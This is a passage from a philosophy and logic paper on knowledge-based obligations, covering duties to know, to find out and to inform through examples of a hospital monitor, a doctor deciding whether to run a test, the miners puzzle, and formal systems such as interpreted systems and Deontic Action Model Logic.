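The obligation to know whether r also implies a conditional obligation. Wr is equivalent to (r → Kr) ∧ (¬r → K¬r), so OWr implies O(r → Kr), which means that it ought to be the case that if there is a robbery, Jones knows it. Because the condition is inside the scope of the obligation, Jones has this duty at all times and does not need detachment to acquire it.

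### Questions as the object of the duty

Hulstijn's *Need to Know* (2008) generalises this repair by replacing knowledge *that* something is so with knowledge of the answer to a question. He uses this to specify what an agent in a given organisational role needs to know. He combines a logic of questions with Standard Deontic Logic and shows that Åqvist's paradox can no longer be derived. Two years before publishing the paradox, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Åqvist had himself proposed that to ask a question is to command the hearer to make the speaker know the answer.

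In Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof's common model of questions, a question divides the possible worlds into groups, one for each complete answer. An agent knows the answer when all the worlds in its information set fall into one group. "Is there a robbery?" makes two groups, and knowing the answer is knowing whether there is one. "Which of the three doors are open?" makes eight. A guard who ought to know the answer has a duty to know that only the first door is open, or that all three are, and so on through the eight cases. No particular answer becomes obligatory as long as the best worlds fall into at least two groups. If they all fall into one, the problem with OK¬r returns, so this generalisation also needs best worlds tied to the role.

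Questions have a practical advantage for anyone who has to write down such duties in advance. Hulstijn applies his logic to access control, the rules about who may see which data. A hospital can lay down that the ward nurse needs to know which drugs a patient is allergic to before anyone has found out which drugs those are. With "knowledge that", the administrator would have to know the answer in order to state the rule, and would have to rewrite it for every patient. (A patient's right to know her test results likewise exists before there are any results.)

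On Hulstijn's account, what counts as an answer also depends on the context. To know who is in bed four, the receptionist may need only a name, while the doctor on call needs to know that it is the man with the drug allergy. A complete specification of the duty must therefore state how much detail the role requires.

### The hospital that must know its patient's condition

The hospital has a duty to be aware at all times of the condition of Mary, the patient with the heart attack. This duty comes from the hospital's role, just as Jones's duty comes from his. Pacuit and colleagues leave this case outside their formalism, which assumes shared values. In their view, the hospital has to set up procedures that guarantee the doctor knows at each moment that treatment is good, written KᵤG(treat).

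Taken literally, this formula runs into Åqvist's paradox again. Knowledge implies truth, so a procedure that guaranteed at every moment that Uma knows it is good to treat Mary would also guarantee that Mary always needs treatment. They speak of treating the next patient, and a busy hospital may always have one, but the formula doesn't work for Mary. The hospital wants G(treat) → KᵤG(treat), which means that whenever treatment is good, the doctor knows that it is.

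Even if the staff shared the hospital's values, the 2006 language couldn't express the hospital's duty. Only actions can be good in that language, and being aware of Mary's condition isn't an action that somebody performs at a moment. Pacuit and colleagues suggest that designing suitable procedures could become a problem about interpreted systems, and they cite Lomuscio and Sergot's work.

An interpreted system describes each agent by a local state, which contains all the information the agent has. A global state consists of all the agents' local states and the state of their environment. An agent's information set contains every global state in which its local state is the same. Lomuscio and Sergot colour each local state green if it is allowed and red if it is not. Oᵢp is true when p is true in every global state where agent i's local state is green. In an earlier paper, *Extending interpreted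 systems with some deontic concepts*, they write this as □(gᵢ → p), where gᵢ means that i's local state is green and □ means "in all global states".

They don't treat the hospital themselves, but we can state its duty in their language, with h for the hospital:

□(gₕ → (Kₕattack ∨ Kₕ¬attack)).

Suppose that the hospital's local state is "alarm", "quiet" or "unplugged", and that while the monitor is plugged in, the alarm sounds exactly when Mary is having a heart attack. "Alarm" and "quiet" are green, and "unplugged" is red. The hospital knows whether she is having an attack in both green states, so the formula is true in every global state. This includes the state in which she has an attack while the monitor is unplugged and the hospital is therefore in violation, which suits a duty that holds at all times. Because "quiet" is green, it does not follow that Mary ought to have a heart attack.

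The colours belong to local states, and this has a consequence for what a well-run hospital knows. If i is green in one global state, it is green in every state that it can't distinguish from that one. So if p is true whenever i is green, i also knows that p whenever it is green:

Oᵢp → OᵢKᵢp.

The principle Oᵢp → OᵢKᵢp has the same form as one that Ramírez Abarca and Broersen adopt for the subjective ought. Suppose the hospital's duty is only to know of a heart attack whenever there is one. By the principle, a hospital that meets this duty also knows that it would know of any attack. By S5, when it doesn't know of an attack, it knows that it doesn't, so it can conclude that Mary isn't having one. In these models, a duty to know of every attack is therefore also a duty to know whether there is one. Lomuscio and Sergot expected the S5 laws for knowledge and their own axioms for Oᵢ to be complete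 together. But neither set of axioms links knowledge with obligation, so the principle doesn't follow from them, and at least this principle has to be added.

Lomuscio and Sergot warn against reading Oᵢp as "it is obligatory for i that p", because it describes only what is the case while i functions correctly. They accept the step from OKp to Op, which is harmless on their interpretation because if the agent has the information that p in every correct state, then p is true in every correct state. They add that people also use "ought to know" in senses that this interpretation doesn't capture.

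Their language also has no operators for time. A hospital that learns of Mary's attack after ten seconds has spent those ten seconds in a red state, and the language cannot express that the hospital has a minute to find out. They mention the possibility of colouring whole courses of events instead of states, which would allow for such delays.

### When the monitor can fail

A real monitor sometimes stays silent during a heart attack. When the monitor is quiet, the hospital can't rule out that it has broken down, so the hospital doesn't know that Mary is well, even if she is and all the equipment works. The formula for the hospital's duty is then false in the model unless we colour "quiet" red, which would put the hospital in violation whenever all is well.

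Lomuscio and Sergot have an operator that helps here. It expresses what agent i knows on the assumption that agent j is functioning correctly, and amounts to Kᵢ(gⱼ → p). Their example is two computers communicating over a channel that can lose messages. The sender repeats one bit until it gets an acknowledgement, and the receiver acknowledges only after it has the bit. When the sender gets an acknowledgement, it therefore knows that the receiver knows the bit. If the receiver can malfunction and acknowledge a bit it never got, the sender knows this only on the assumption that the receiver works. A third agent that blocks false acknowledgements helps only on the assumption that this agent works.

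In the same way, we can require the hospital to know, on the assumption that the monitor works, whether Mary is having an attack. It meets this requirement if the monitor is connected but not if it is unplugged. However, what is known on an assumption may be false. If the monitor has broken and Mary is having an attack, the hospital "knows" on this assumption that she is well, so it meets the weaker requirement without knowing her condition.

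### Being informed and making inquiries

The broken monitor example shows that the phrase "duty to find out" covers two different duties. One is to know something, which is a state, and the other is to inquire, which is an act. An agent can fulfil either duty without fulfilling the other. A doctor who runs the right test and gets a false negative has inquired honestly but does not know. If Ann calls round and tells Uma, unasked, that Sam is ill, Uma knows it without having inquired.

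The two duties also differ in how long they last. A doctor fulfills her duty to run a test once she has run it, whatever the result. The hospital's duty to be aware of Mary's condition requires it to keep knowing her condition, so a reading from this morning is not enough tonight.

Colouring states suits a duty to know, because a state in which the hospital is ignorant can be red regardless of how the ignorance came about. Labelling actions is more natural for a duty to inquire. In *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025), at least one of the actions open to an agent at each stage is allowed, and the agent ought to perform an allowed action. Which actions are allowed depends only on what has happened up to that stage. If connecting the monitor is the only allowed action, the hospital fulfils its obligation by connecting it, even if the monitor later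 breaks down. The label has to be specific, though, because a perfunctory glance at the patient might also count as an inquiry.

"Ought implies can" also applies differently to the two duties. In the stit logics of the previous section, an agent ought to see to it that p only if one of its choices guarantees p. Suppose Uma can find out whether Sam is ill only by running a test that may give no clear result. None of her choices guarantees that she will know, so in these logics she has no duty to see to it that she knows. But she can guarantee that she runs the test, so she can still have a duty to run it.

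## When an agent ought to find out before acting

Whether Uma has a duty to run a test depends on how we compare her options. Suppose she suspects that Sam is ill and nobody is going to tell her. She can treat him now, do nothing, or run a test at a cost of c and then decide. The test is perfect, meaning that it comes out positive exactly when Sam is ill. It does not affect his health, and the result arrives in time for treatment. The outcomes have the values that Pacuit and colleagues gave them, minus c wherever she tests:

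| | Sam is ill | Sam is well |
|---|---|---|
| Treat him now | 1 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Test, then treat him only if he is ill | 1 − c | 2 − c |

If the test is cheap and she has no idea whether Sam is ill, most people would say she ought to run it. Few of the definitions of obligation in the earlier sections imply this.

### Why testing is never a good action

Uma has a knowledge-based obligation to test only if every best continuation of every situation she cannot rule out contains a test. This condition is never met, even when the test is free.

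To prove it, we take any situation and any best continuation in which Uma tests, and we replace the test with a tick of the clock, leaving everything else unchanged, including what she does for Sam. The new history is worth c more, so it is at least as good, and it contains no test. So in every situation, some best continuation contains no test. If Sam is ill, Uma treats him on a hunch in that continuation, and if he is well, she leaves him alone. Testing is not good in either case, so she cannot know that it is.

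The same argument covers default obligations, because testing is not good in the situations she finds plausible either. If the test has any downside, no best continuation contains it. Uma then may not test, by the 2006 definition of what an agent may do, and she knows that she may not. Delay counts as a downside. If treating Sam later is worth less than treating him sooner, a test that takes an hour reduces the value of the outcome by whatever that hour is worth.

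The proof relies on lucky guesses, because it needs histories in which Uma treats Sam without having found out that he is ill. Pacuit and colleagues already exclude from the protocol the histories in which she knows that he is ill and neglects him. If the protocol also excluded those in which she treats him without knowing that he is ill, testing would be good whenever Sam is ill and c is less than 1, since she could not treat him without testing. But if he is well, she could still do nothing without testing, so she still would not know that testing is good. If we also removed the histories in which she leaves him alone without knowing that he is well, every remaining history would contain a test, and testing would be good whatever the values were.

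We can better derive the duty by valuing the knowledge itself. Muñoz and Spencer point out in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'* that if knowledge is good in its own right, it may be that an agent objectively ought to learn something. Suppose that knowing Sam's condition adds b to the value of a history and that Uma can get this knowledge only by testing. Testing is then good in every situation if b is greater than c. This account fits the hospital, whose role requires it to know Mary's condition. It fits Uma less well, because she wants to know Sam's condition only to treat him properly.

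Su's definition of obligation does no better, because it depends on the best worlds in Uma's whole information set. In these worlds Sam is well and Uma leaves him untreated. The definition therefore implies that she has no duty to run a free test and that she has a duty not to run one that costs anything.

### Dominance and the free test

The subjective ought of Broersen and Ramírez Abarca can require a test, but only under narrow conditions. Suppose the test is free and Uma is certain to act correctly on the result. Testing then does as well as treating Sam now if he is ill, and better if he is well. It does as well as doing nothing if he is well, and better if he is ill. Testing therefore dominates both alternatives. It is her only subjectively optimal choice, so she ought to test.

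This obligation disappears if testing has any cost c, however small. If Sam is ill, treating him now is worth 1 and testing is worth 1 − c. If he is well, doing nothing is worth 2 and testing is worth 2 − c. Testing no longer dominates either alternative, so Uma has no duty to test, even if the test costs a penny and Sam would die if an illness went untreated. As long as c is below 1, neither alternative dominates testing, so she has no duty to avoid it either. If c is 1 or more, both alternatives dominate testing.

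No refinement of the dominance ordering could make it obligatory for Uma to pay for a test, as long as subjective obligations never contradict objective ones. In each column some other choice does better, so objectively she ought not to pay.

The duty to test also depends on the assumption that Uma will act correctly on the result. When she chooses to test, she leaves open what she will do afterward. If Sam is ill, one of the histories still open is that she ignores a positive result and sends him home, which is worth 0. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca require every history under the better choice to be at least as good as every history under the worse one. Testing doesn't meet this requirement when compared with treating him now, so Uma has no duty to test, even if the test is free.

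We can restore the duty by comparing whole plans instead of single choices. For example, Uma might test Sam and treat him only if he is ill, or test him and treat him regardless. When the test is free, the plan to test and follow the result dominates every other plan, so she ought to carry it out. Since the plan includes testing, closure under logical consequence implies that she ought to test.

A case by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, which Muñoz and Spencer discuss, casts doubt on this last step. Someone invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, but if he accepted, he would keep putting it off, which would be worse than declining. Jackson and Pargetter hold that he ought to accept and write, but ought not to accept. If Uma would panic at a positive result and do the wrong thing, they could similarly hold that she ought to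 test and follow the result, but ought not to test. People who reject their view will say that she ought to test and has no excuse for panicking.

Testing also fails to dominate whenever the test can give a wrong result. Even if a free test is right 99 times in 100, there is a history in which Sam is ill, the result is negative and Uma leaves him untreated. In that history, testing does worse than treating him now, so it does not dominate. Since every real test can err, on this account a doctor never has a duty to run one.

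### What a test is worth

Expected value gives a more reasonable answer. Let p be the probability that Sam is ill. If Uma will act correctly on a perfect test, her options have these expected values:

- Treating him now: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1.
- Doing nothing: p × 0 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − 2p.
- Testing: p × (1 − c) + (1 − p) × (2 − c) = 2 − p − c.

Testing is better than treating him now when c is less than 1 − p, and better than doing nothing when c is less than p. Uma is therefore obligated to test exactly when c is less than the smaller of p and 1 − p. If c equals the smaller of these, testing ties with the better alternative, and she may do either.

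This threshold arises because, with these values, every mistake lowers the value of the outcome by 1, whether Uma treats a healthy man or neglects a sick one. Without a test, her best option is to act on the likelier possibility, and the probability that she is wrong is the smaller of p and 1 − p. A perfect test removes this risk, so its value equals that probability. It is worth 0.5 if illness is as likely as not, 0.1 if the chance of illness is 10 or 90 per cent, and nothing if she is already certain.

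A less reliable test is worth less. Suppose that p is 0.5 and that the test is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not Sam is ill. If he is ill, Uma treats him with probability 0.9, which gives an expected value of 0.9. If he is well, she leaves him alone with probability 0.9 and treats him with probability 0.1, which gives 1.9. On average, testing is worth 1.4 − c, while treating him now and doing nothing are each worth 1, so she ought to test if c is less than 0.4. That threshold is again the reduction in her chance of a mistake, from 0.5 to 0.1.

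More generally, if the chance of illness is p, a test that is right with probability q is worth q minus the larger of p and 1 − p, or nothing if that is negative. A test that is right 90 per cent of the time is therefore worth doing only when the chance of illness is between 10 and 90 per cent. If the chance is 95 per cent, it would still be about 68 per cent after a negative result, so Uma ought to treat Sam whatever the result, and the test is worth nothing to her.

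This also limits how long she has to go on testing. Suppose that p was 0.5 and one 90 per cent test has come out positive, so the chance of illness is now 90 per cent. Uma could run a second test of the same kind, with independent errors. If it is positive, she treats Sam, as she would have done anyway. If it is negative, the chance of illness returns to 50 per cent, where treating him and doing nothing are equally good. The second test is therefore worth something only because a third could then give her reason to choose one over the other. Given the option of a third test, she ought to run the second only if each test costs less than about 0.06. The limit for the first test was 0.4.

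The size of the stakes also matters. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen take an example from the 1982 film *The Verdict*, in which an anaesthetist relies on a mistaken chart. The anaesthetic is safe if the patient has eaten nothing for at least eight hours and deadly otherwise. Their model assigns a value of 1 to a safe anaesthetic, 0 to withholding it and −1 to the patient's death. In the model, the anaesthetist thinks an empty stomach is nine times as likely as a full one. Giving the anaesthetic therefore has an expected value of 0.8, so she ought to give it.

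The model does not include the option of asking the patient. If the patient would answer truthfully, asking first would be worth 0.9 minus its cost, because the agent would give the anaesthetic only when it was safe. She therefore ought to ask if asking costs less than 0.1. But a value of −1 makes a death only as bad as a safe anaesthetic is good. If we change it to −100, giving the anaesthetic without asking is worth −9.1, so withholding it is better if she does not ask. She then ought to ask if asking costs less than 0.9. The order of the outcomes is the same in both versions, so an account that uses only their order cannot explain the difference.

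All these calculations assume that the agent will use what she learns. In Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's logic, her probabilities apply to whole histories, including her own later choices. Suppose p is 0.5 and Uma thinks there is a probability s that she will act on the result of a perfect test, and that otherwise she will do what she would have done without it. The test is then worth s/2. If she is sure that she will ignore the result, she has no duty to obtain it.

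### Good's theorem on free information

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent agent in Leonard Savage's decision theory always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Frank Ramsey had already reached a similar result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson had anticipated the argument in 1931. They were asking why anyone should want more evidence if a probability is always relative to the evidence one has. Obligations raise a similar question, because if what Uma ought to do depends on what she knows, it is not obvious why she should ever have to learn more.

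Let P(e) be the probability of a test result e, and let V(a | e) be the expected value of an act a given that result. The two ways of deciding then have these values:

- If the agent decides now, she picks one act for all results, and gets the maximum over a of Σ P(e) V(a | e).
- If she decides after the test, she picks an act for each result, and gets Σ P(e) × (the maximum over a of V(a | e)).

Deciding after the test is at least as good as deciding now, because the agent can still perform the act that is best now, whatever the result. It is strictly better unless one act would be best after every possible result. If the test is perfect and free, Uma therefore has a duty to test whenever she is uncertain whether Sam is ill. If Sam has a 95 per cent chance of being ill and the test is 90 per cent accurate, treating him is best after either result, so Uma may run the free test but has no duty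 to. If the test has a fixed cost, the most she should pay is the difference between the value of deciding after the test and the value of deciding now.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The test has no cost of any kind, including delay, and every act available before it is still available afterwards.
- Running the test does not change the facts that determine how well the acts turn out.
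- The agent updates by conditionalisation, which means that her new probability for illness after a result is her old probability for illness given that result.
- She maximises expected value now, will do so after the test, and expects this of herself.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, considers the theorem's general conclusion clearly false and examines the proof's assumptions. These assumptions fail in many medical cases. A biopsy can cause an infection, which changes the patient's health. A patient may suffer from learning that he has an untreatable disease, and this suffering counts against testing even if the test is free. A doctor who tends to overreact to weak positive results may do more harm with them than without them. In such cases a doctor may have no duty to find out, and may even have a duty not to.

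Good's theorem concerns only the value of information for making decisions. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, treats this pragmatic value separately from epistemic value, which does not depend on any decision. The theorem can therefore support Uma's duty to test before treating Sam, but not a duty to know something that would not affect what anyone does.

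### The miners and the argument against paying for information

The miners' puzzle shows why a duty to find out cannot come from the objective ought. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, trace the case to Donald Regan, by way of Derek Parfit, and turn it into a paradox. If the miners are in shaft A, the rescuer ought to block A, and if they are in shaft B, she ought to block B. They are in one or the other, so either she ought to block A or she ought to block B. Yet she clearly ought to block neither, because doing so is certain to save nine of the ten miners.

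The same reasoning would forbid Uma to pay for a test. If Sam is ill, she ought to treat him without paying for a test, and if he is well, she ought to leave him alone, again without paying. He is either ill or well, so she ought not to pay. This argument would also rule out paying for any other information that is useful only as a guide to action.

Kolodny and MacFarlane respond by denying that "if p, then q" and p always yield q. Epistemic detachment is a less drastic restriction, but it does not avoid the problem in logics like Su's. It doesn't apply here, since Uma knows neither that Sam is ill nor that he is well, but the conclusion follows without detachment. If q is obligatory given p and also given ¬p, then q is obligatory unconditionally, because the best worlds overall are the best p-worlds, the best ¬p-worlds, or some of each. When q is "Uma does not test", Uma therefore has a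 duty not to test, as she did under Su's definition above.

If actions are ranked by expected value, reasoning by cases fails here, as it should. Treating Sam is better than paying for a test if he is ill, and doing nothing is better if he is well. But without the test, Uma has to choose between treating him and doing nothing before she knows whether he is ill, so either choice may be worse on average than testing.

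It would not help to say that Uma ought to do whatever is most likely to be best. G. E. Moore thought we could justifiably say that we ought to do something if it is probably the best action in light of all the facts. Kolodny and MacFarlane reply that the rescuer ought to block neither shaft, despite being certain that this is not the best action. Uma is equally certain that paying for a test is not the best action. Kolodny and MacFarlane also describe a driver approaching a blind intersection on a country road. There is very probably no car coming, so speeding through is very probably best in light of all the facts, but the driver ought not to do it. Slowing down to look is in effect a test that takes a few seconds, which is worthwhile if the danger is a collision, though perhaps not if it is a mud puddle.

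Muñoz and Spencer use the miners case to question how much authority the objective ought has. They conclude that knowing you objectively ought to do something does not entail that you subjectively ought to do it. The rescuer knows that she objectively ought to block a shaft, since this follows whichever shaft the miners are in, but she subjectively ought not to. Uma's test is a more ordinary example. She knows that she objectively ought to skip the test, but if it is cheap and she is uncertain enough, she subjectively ought to run it. Anyone who rejects Muñoz and Spencer's conclusion has to deny that people ever ought to pay for information as a means to acting well.

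What the rescuer ought to do in the miners' case also changes if she can find out where the miners are. Suppose she could listen at the shafts first, but the delay would kill c miners on average. She would then save 10 − c miners on average, compared with nine if she blocked neither shaft, so she ought to listen if c is less than one. If she had to block one of the shafts, she would save only five on average without listening, so she ought to listen if c is less than five. The option of blocking neither therefore reduces the value of the information from five lives to one. Doctors often have a similar option, such as a broad treatment that works tolerably well for every likely diagnosis.

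### Tests in Deontic Action Model Logic

Cignarale published a logic in May 2026, Deontic Action Model Logic, that seems well suited to these cases because it combines action models with expected value. Each world has a number for how desirable it is. A decision point is an action model that contains at least two actions, all open to the same agent. To find the expected value of an action, we update the model with it and average the desirability of the worlds that the agent cannot then rule out. The formula O(a | φ), which Cignarale reads as "the agent ought to perform a under the assumption that φ", is true when three conditions hold:

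- a is possible;
- φ is true after a;
- no other action at the decision point has a higher expected value than a.

The model of the miners has six worlds, one for each combination of a shaft and a number of miners saved (ten, nine or none). The precondition of each action determines which worlds could result from it. Blocking shaft A, for instance, leaves two worlds, one where the miners are in A and all ten survive and one where they are in B and none do. The average number saved is 5 for blocking either shaft and 9 for blocking neither, matching the scores given earlier, so the rescuer ought to block neither.

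This solution needs a small correction. The precondition for blocking neither is met only in the worlds where nine miners survive. The formula that the rescuer ought to block neither is therefore false, as defined, in a world where all ten survive, although Cignarale intends it to hold throughout the model. We can fix this by requiring only that the action be possible in some world that the agent cannot rule out.

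The definition also gives an unexpected result when actions tie. If Sam is equally likely to be ill or healthy and Uma cannot test him, treating him and doing nothing both have an expected value of 1, so the definition implies that she ought to do each of them. Cignarale accepts that obligations can conflict, but Uma faces no conflict here, and it is more natural to say that she may do either. The doxastic ought of Ramírez Abarca and Broersen avoids this result because it requires only what all the best choices have in common.

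The condition φ has no effect on the averages, so it also differs from the condition in a conditional obligation. Suppose Uma considers three situations equally likely, and Sam is ill in one of them. Treating him averages 1 and doing nothing averages 4/3, so treating him is not a best action. "Uma ought to treat Sam under the assumption that he is ill" is therefore false, even if he is ill.

Information by itself adds nothing to an action's expected value, because an action leaves the desirability of every world unchanged and the definition of expected value contains no term for uncertainty. Cignarale, however, writes that an action is most desirable when it greatly reduces uncertainty and also has better consequences. In an example with four equally likely worlds, Sam is ill or well and Uma treats him or does not. If he is ill, the value is 1 with treatment and 0 without it. If he is well,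 the value is 1 with treatment and 2 without it. The average is 1. After a positive test result, only the worlds in which he is ill remain, and their average is 0.5. After a negative result, the average is 1.5. The two results are equally likely, so the average over both is still 1.

For any test, if we weight the average after each result by the probability of that result, we get back the average from before the test. In Good's proof, the gain comes entirely from choosing the best act after each result. A test therefore has value in this logic only if the calculation includes a later decision.

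The logic allows one decision to follow another, and it can express that an agent ought to perform a under the assumption that she then ought to perform b. But this is true only if a already has the highest expected value at its own decision point, before anyone has chosen b. So what Uma will do with the result cannot raise the value of the test. If Sam is as likely to be ill as not, a free test has the same expected value as treating him now or doing nothing, and a test that costs anything has a lower expected value than either.

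Another difficulty is that Uma chooses whether to test but not what the result will be, whereas every action at a decision point is something the agent can choose. If we list "test with a positive result" and "test with a negative result" as separate actions, the negative one has the highest average. It follows that when Sam is well, Uma ought to get a negative result. Cignarale leaves non-deterministic choice to future work, but a test needs something like it. With it, we could work backwards by finding the best later action for each result, averaging their values and subtracting c. This gives 1.5 − c when p is 0.5, as in the earlier calculation.

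The printed axiom for negation, which leaves out the condition that a is a best action, has serious consequences for such cases. Together with the axiom for conjunction, it makes every possible action obligatory:

1. O(a | p ∧ ¬p) is equivalent to O(a | p) ∧ O(a | ¬p), by the axiom for conjunction.
2. O(a | ¬p) implies ¬O(a | p), by the axiom for negation, so O(a | p ∧ ¬p) is false.
3. O(a | ¬(p ∧ ¬p)) is equivalent to "a is possible and ¬O(a | p ∧ ¬p)", again by the axiom for negation.
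4. Therefore O(a | ¬(p ∧ ¬p)) is equivalent to "a is possible".

Since ¬(p ∧ ¬p) is always true, the rescuer would have a duty to block A whenever she could, and Uma would have a duty to test however great the drawbacks. Cignarale's soundness proof includes the missing condition in every line except the last. If we restore the condition, step 4 correctly makes action *a* obligatory when it is both possible and best. The translation in the completeness proof needs the same change.

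Even the corrected axioms cannot show that a test is worth its cost. They treat "a has the highest expected value" as a simple proposition and ensure only that some action has this property and that, whenever an action has it, the agent knows that it does. The language has no terms for costs or probabilities, so we have to do the arithmetic in the model.

### Whether the agent still has to know

Expected value gives Uma a duty to test when it seems she should have one, but someone may object that it abandons the idea behind knowledge-based obligations. Pacuit and colleagues began with the thought that people have no duty to respond to a problem they do not know about. Under expected value, Uma may have a duty to test Sam even though she does not know that he is ill and knows that testing is not a good action in their sense. Since any neighbour might be ill, she might also seem to have a duty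 to test all of them.

The threshold prevents this in most cases. If a neighbour has a 1 per cent chance of being ill, Uma should accept a burden of at most 0.01 to find out, and even knocking on the door may exceed that. The hospital's position is different because Mary's risk is high, a missed heart attack may kill her, and watching a monitor is a small burden. On this account, Uma and the hospital differ partly in the probabilities and burdens they face, and partly because of the hospital's special role.

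Defenders of expected value can also reply that the agent still has to know which action has the highest expected value. In Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's logic, an agent who has a doxastic obligation always knows that she has it. The anaesthetist in their example knows that, by her own probabilities, she ought to give the anaesthetic, but not whether she objectively ought to. Similarly, Uma can know that testing has a higher expected value than its alternatives without knowing whether Sam is ill.

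This reply is correct but proves less than it seems to, because a requirement that agents know their own expected values rules nothing out if they always know them. It also gives the wrong result for someone with unreasonable confidence. If Uma is certain for no good reason that Sam is well, then p is 0, the test is worth nothing to her, and she has no duty to run it. The probabilities must therefore be the ones her evidence supports. Muñoz and Spencer similarly consider only agents whose beliefs are reasonable given their evidence.

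The knowledge requirement matters when the agent can be unsure what her evidence supports. Suppose Uma can tell only that the probability of illness is between 0.2 and 0.6. A perfect test is then worth between 0.2 and 0.5. If it costs less than 0.2, she knows she ought to run it, and if it costs more than 0.5, she knows she need not. If the cost falls between those values, she does not know whether she ought to run the test, so she has no knowledge-based duty to do so. This account keeps the form of the 2006 definition but replaces "the action is good" with "the action has the highest expected value".

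Under the revised duty, new information can remove obligations as well as add them. Pacuit and colleagues could prove that it only adds them because, in their account, learning something never changes whether an action is good in a given situation. The revised duty depends on expected values, which do change when the agent learns something. Once Uma has the result of a perfect test, the probability of illness is 0 or 1, so another test would be worth nothing and she no longer has a duty to test.

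## Duties to tell others what they need to know

Uma cannot have a knowledge-based obligation to test Sam, but someone else may already have the information she lacks. Sam's daughter Ann saw him vomit. Pacuit and colleagues set out, in part, to prove formally that Ann ought to tell Uma. Their argument succeeds, but only with an added assumption about what Uma does when nobody tells her anything.

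### Ann's obligation to speak

Suppose that Sam has vomited, Ann has not yet spoken and Uma has not treated him. Ann sees every kind of event in the model, so her information set contains only histories that share the actual past. If telling Uma is good, Ann therefore knows that it is. The argument that it is good runs as follows:

1. The best continuations are those in which Uma treats Sam. They are worth 1, and all others are worth 0.
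2. Uma treats Sam only if she knows that he is ill.
3. She can learn that he is ill only from Ann's message, m.
4. Every best continuation therefore contains m, so m is good.

Ann knows that Sam is ill and that Uma does not know it. She also knows that after her message m, Uma would know that treating Sam is good, which Pacuit and colleagues write as Kₐ[m]KᵤG(r). The message would give Uma an obligation she does not yet have. In practice Ann can't be certain what Uma has heard, but a justified belief that Uma is unaware of the illness is enough for a default obligation to tell her.

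The protocol in the 2006 paper does not support the claim that Uma treats Sam only if she knows he is ill. It requires m to come after v but puts no such restriction on r, so it contains histories in which Uma treats Sam on a hunch. These histories are also worth 1, and some contain no message, so telling Uma is not a good action, for the same reason that testing was not.

Later in the paper, Pacuit and colleagues state the missing assumption, which is that Ann knows that Uma will treat Sam at the next moment if and only if Uma knows he is ill. They say this follows from common knowledge of ethicality, their earlier assumption that everyone is ethical and that this is common knowledge. But only one direction follows. An ethical Uma will treat Sam if she knows he is ill, but her values also allow her to treat him without knowing. If she thinks he is more likely ill than well, treating him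 has the higher expected value.

Default beliefs can supply the other half. Suppose that neighbours are normally well, so the innermost sphere contains only histories in which Sam is well. Until Ann speaks, Uma justifiably believes that it is best to leave him alone. If she acts on this belief, she will not treat him on a hunch. Ann is therefore obliged to speak, because Uma, not knowing that Sam is ill, would predictably do the wrong thing.

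### Whether Uma will act, and whether she will believe Ann

Pacuit and colleagues remark that Ann has no obligation to tell Uma if she justifiably believes that Uma would not treat Sam anyway. Their definition gives this result only if the protocol contains no history in which Uma treats him. Every continuation is then worth 0, with or without the message, so the message is not good. But if Uma treats Sam in even one possible continuation, that continuation is the best, and Ann ought to tell Uma even if that continuation is very unlikely.

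Expected value gives a more sensible answer. Let e be the probability that Uma treats Sam if Ann tells her, and h the probability that she treats him if Ann does not. Telling her raises the expected value by e − h. If e is 0.9 and h is 0.1, Ann ought to tell her as long as the downsides of telling her amount to less than 0.8. This calculation doesn't require the protocol to exclude hunches or neglect.

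The argument also depends on messages being truthful. If Ann might be lying, Uma can hear m without coming to know that Sam is ill. If Uma treats him only when she knows he is ill, she will then never treat him, so the message is useless and Ann has no obligation to send it, even if she is telling the truth tonight. If Ann had a reputation for false alarms, she might instead have to bring Uma to see Sam for herself.

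Pacuit and colleagues also derive truthfulness from common knowledge of ethicality, but people with the same values can still fail to communicate. Suppose Ann says whatever comes into her head about her father Sam's health, and Uma ignores all of it. Both want the best for Sam, but neither can improve matters by changing only her own behaviour. As well as shared values, they need a shared practice of meaning what they say. Given that practice, they don't need infinitely many levels of knowledge. Here it is enough for Uma to know that Ann is truthful and for Ann to know that Uma knows this, and ordinary knowledge operators can express both conditions.

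The 2006 paper uses a stronger formula, on which Uma knows that Ann sends a message if and only if Sam is ill. This can't be true while Sam is ill and Ann has not yet sent one, which is when her obligation matters. The formula makes sense if it allows a short delay. If Uma knows that Ann always reports an illness within the hour, she can infer from an hour's silence that Sam was well an hour ago. A reliable informant can therefore make a test unnecessary, but her silence is misleading if she ever fails to report an illness.

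### Why Ann's obligation is easier to derive than Uma's

Once the protocol rules out treatment on a hunch, telling and testing are both good actions when Sam is ill, provided that neither is too burdensome. Ann knows that telling is good because she knows that Sam is ill, but Uma can't know that running the test is good without knowing its result.

Expected value can support both a duty to find out and a duty to tell, but the two can differ greatly in strength. Suppose Uma puts the chance that Sam is ill at 10 per cent, so that a perfect test is worth 0.1 to her. Ann knows that Sam is ill and that Uma will do nothing unless she hears about it. If Uma is sure to treat Sam once she knows, telling her raises the value from 0 to 1. Ann therefore ought to accept ten times as much burden to tell Uma as Uma ought to accept to find out for herself.

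### The nurse who knows about the allergy

Rebecca's case differs from Ann's because Uma will give the wrong drug unless she gets the message. Uma has a default obligation to give drug d, written BᵤG(d). Rebecca knows this, written KᵦBᵤG(d), and also knows that the patient is allergic to d. Pacuit and colleagues conclude that Rebecca has an obligation to tell Uma about the allergy.

The argument here relies more on common knowledge of ethicality. The best continuations are those in which Uma gives d′. Unless she hears about the allergy, an ethical Uma would act on her default obligation and give d. If only Rebecca can tell her, every best continuation therefore contains Rebecca's message.

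Cignarale puts numbers on a version with two nurses. Alice has to choose the drug and does not know that the patient has the allergy. Bethany knows, but Alice believes that she doesn't. With the success rates given earlier, the expected values are:

| | Drug d | Drug d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, before Bethany tells her | 50 | 40 |
| Alice, after Bethany tells her | 0 | 40 |
| Bethany, throughout | 0 | 40 |

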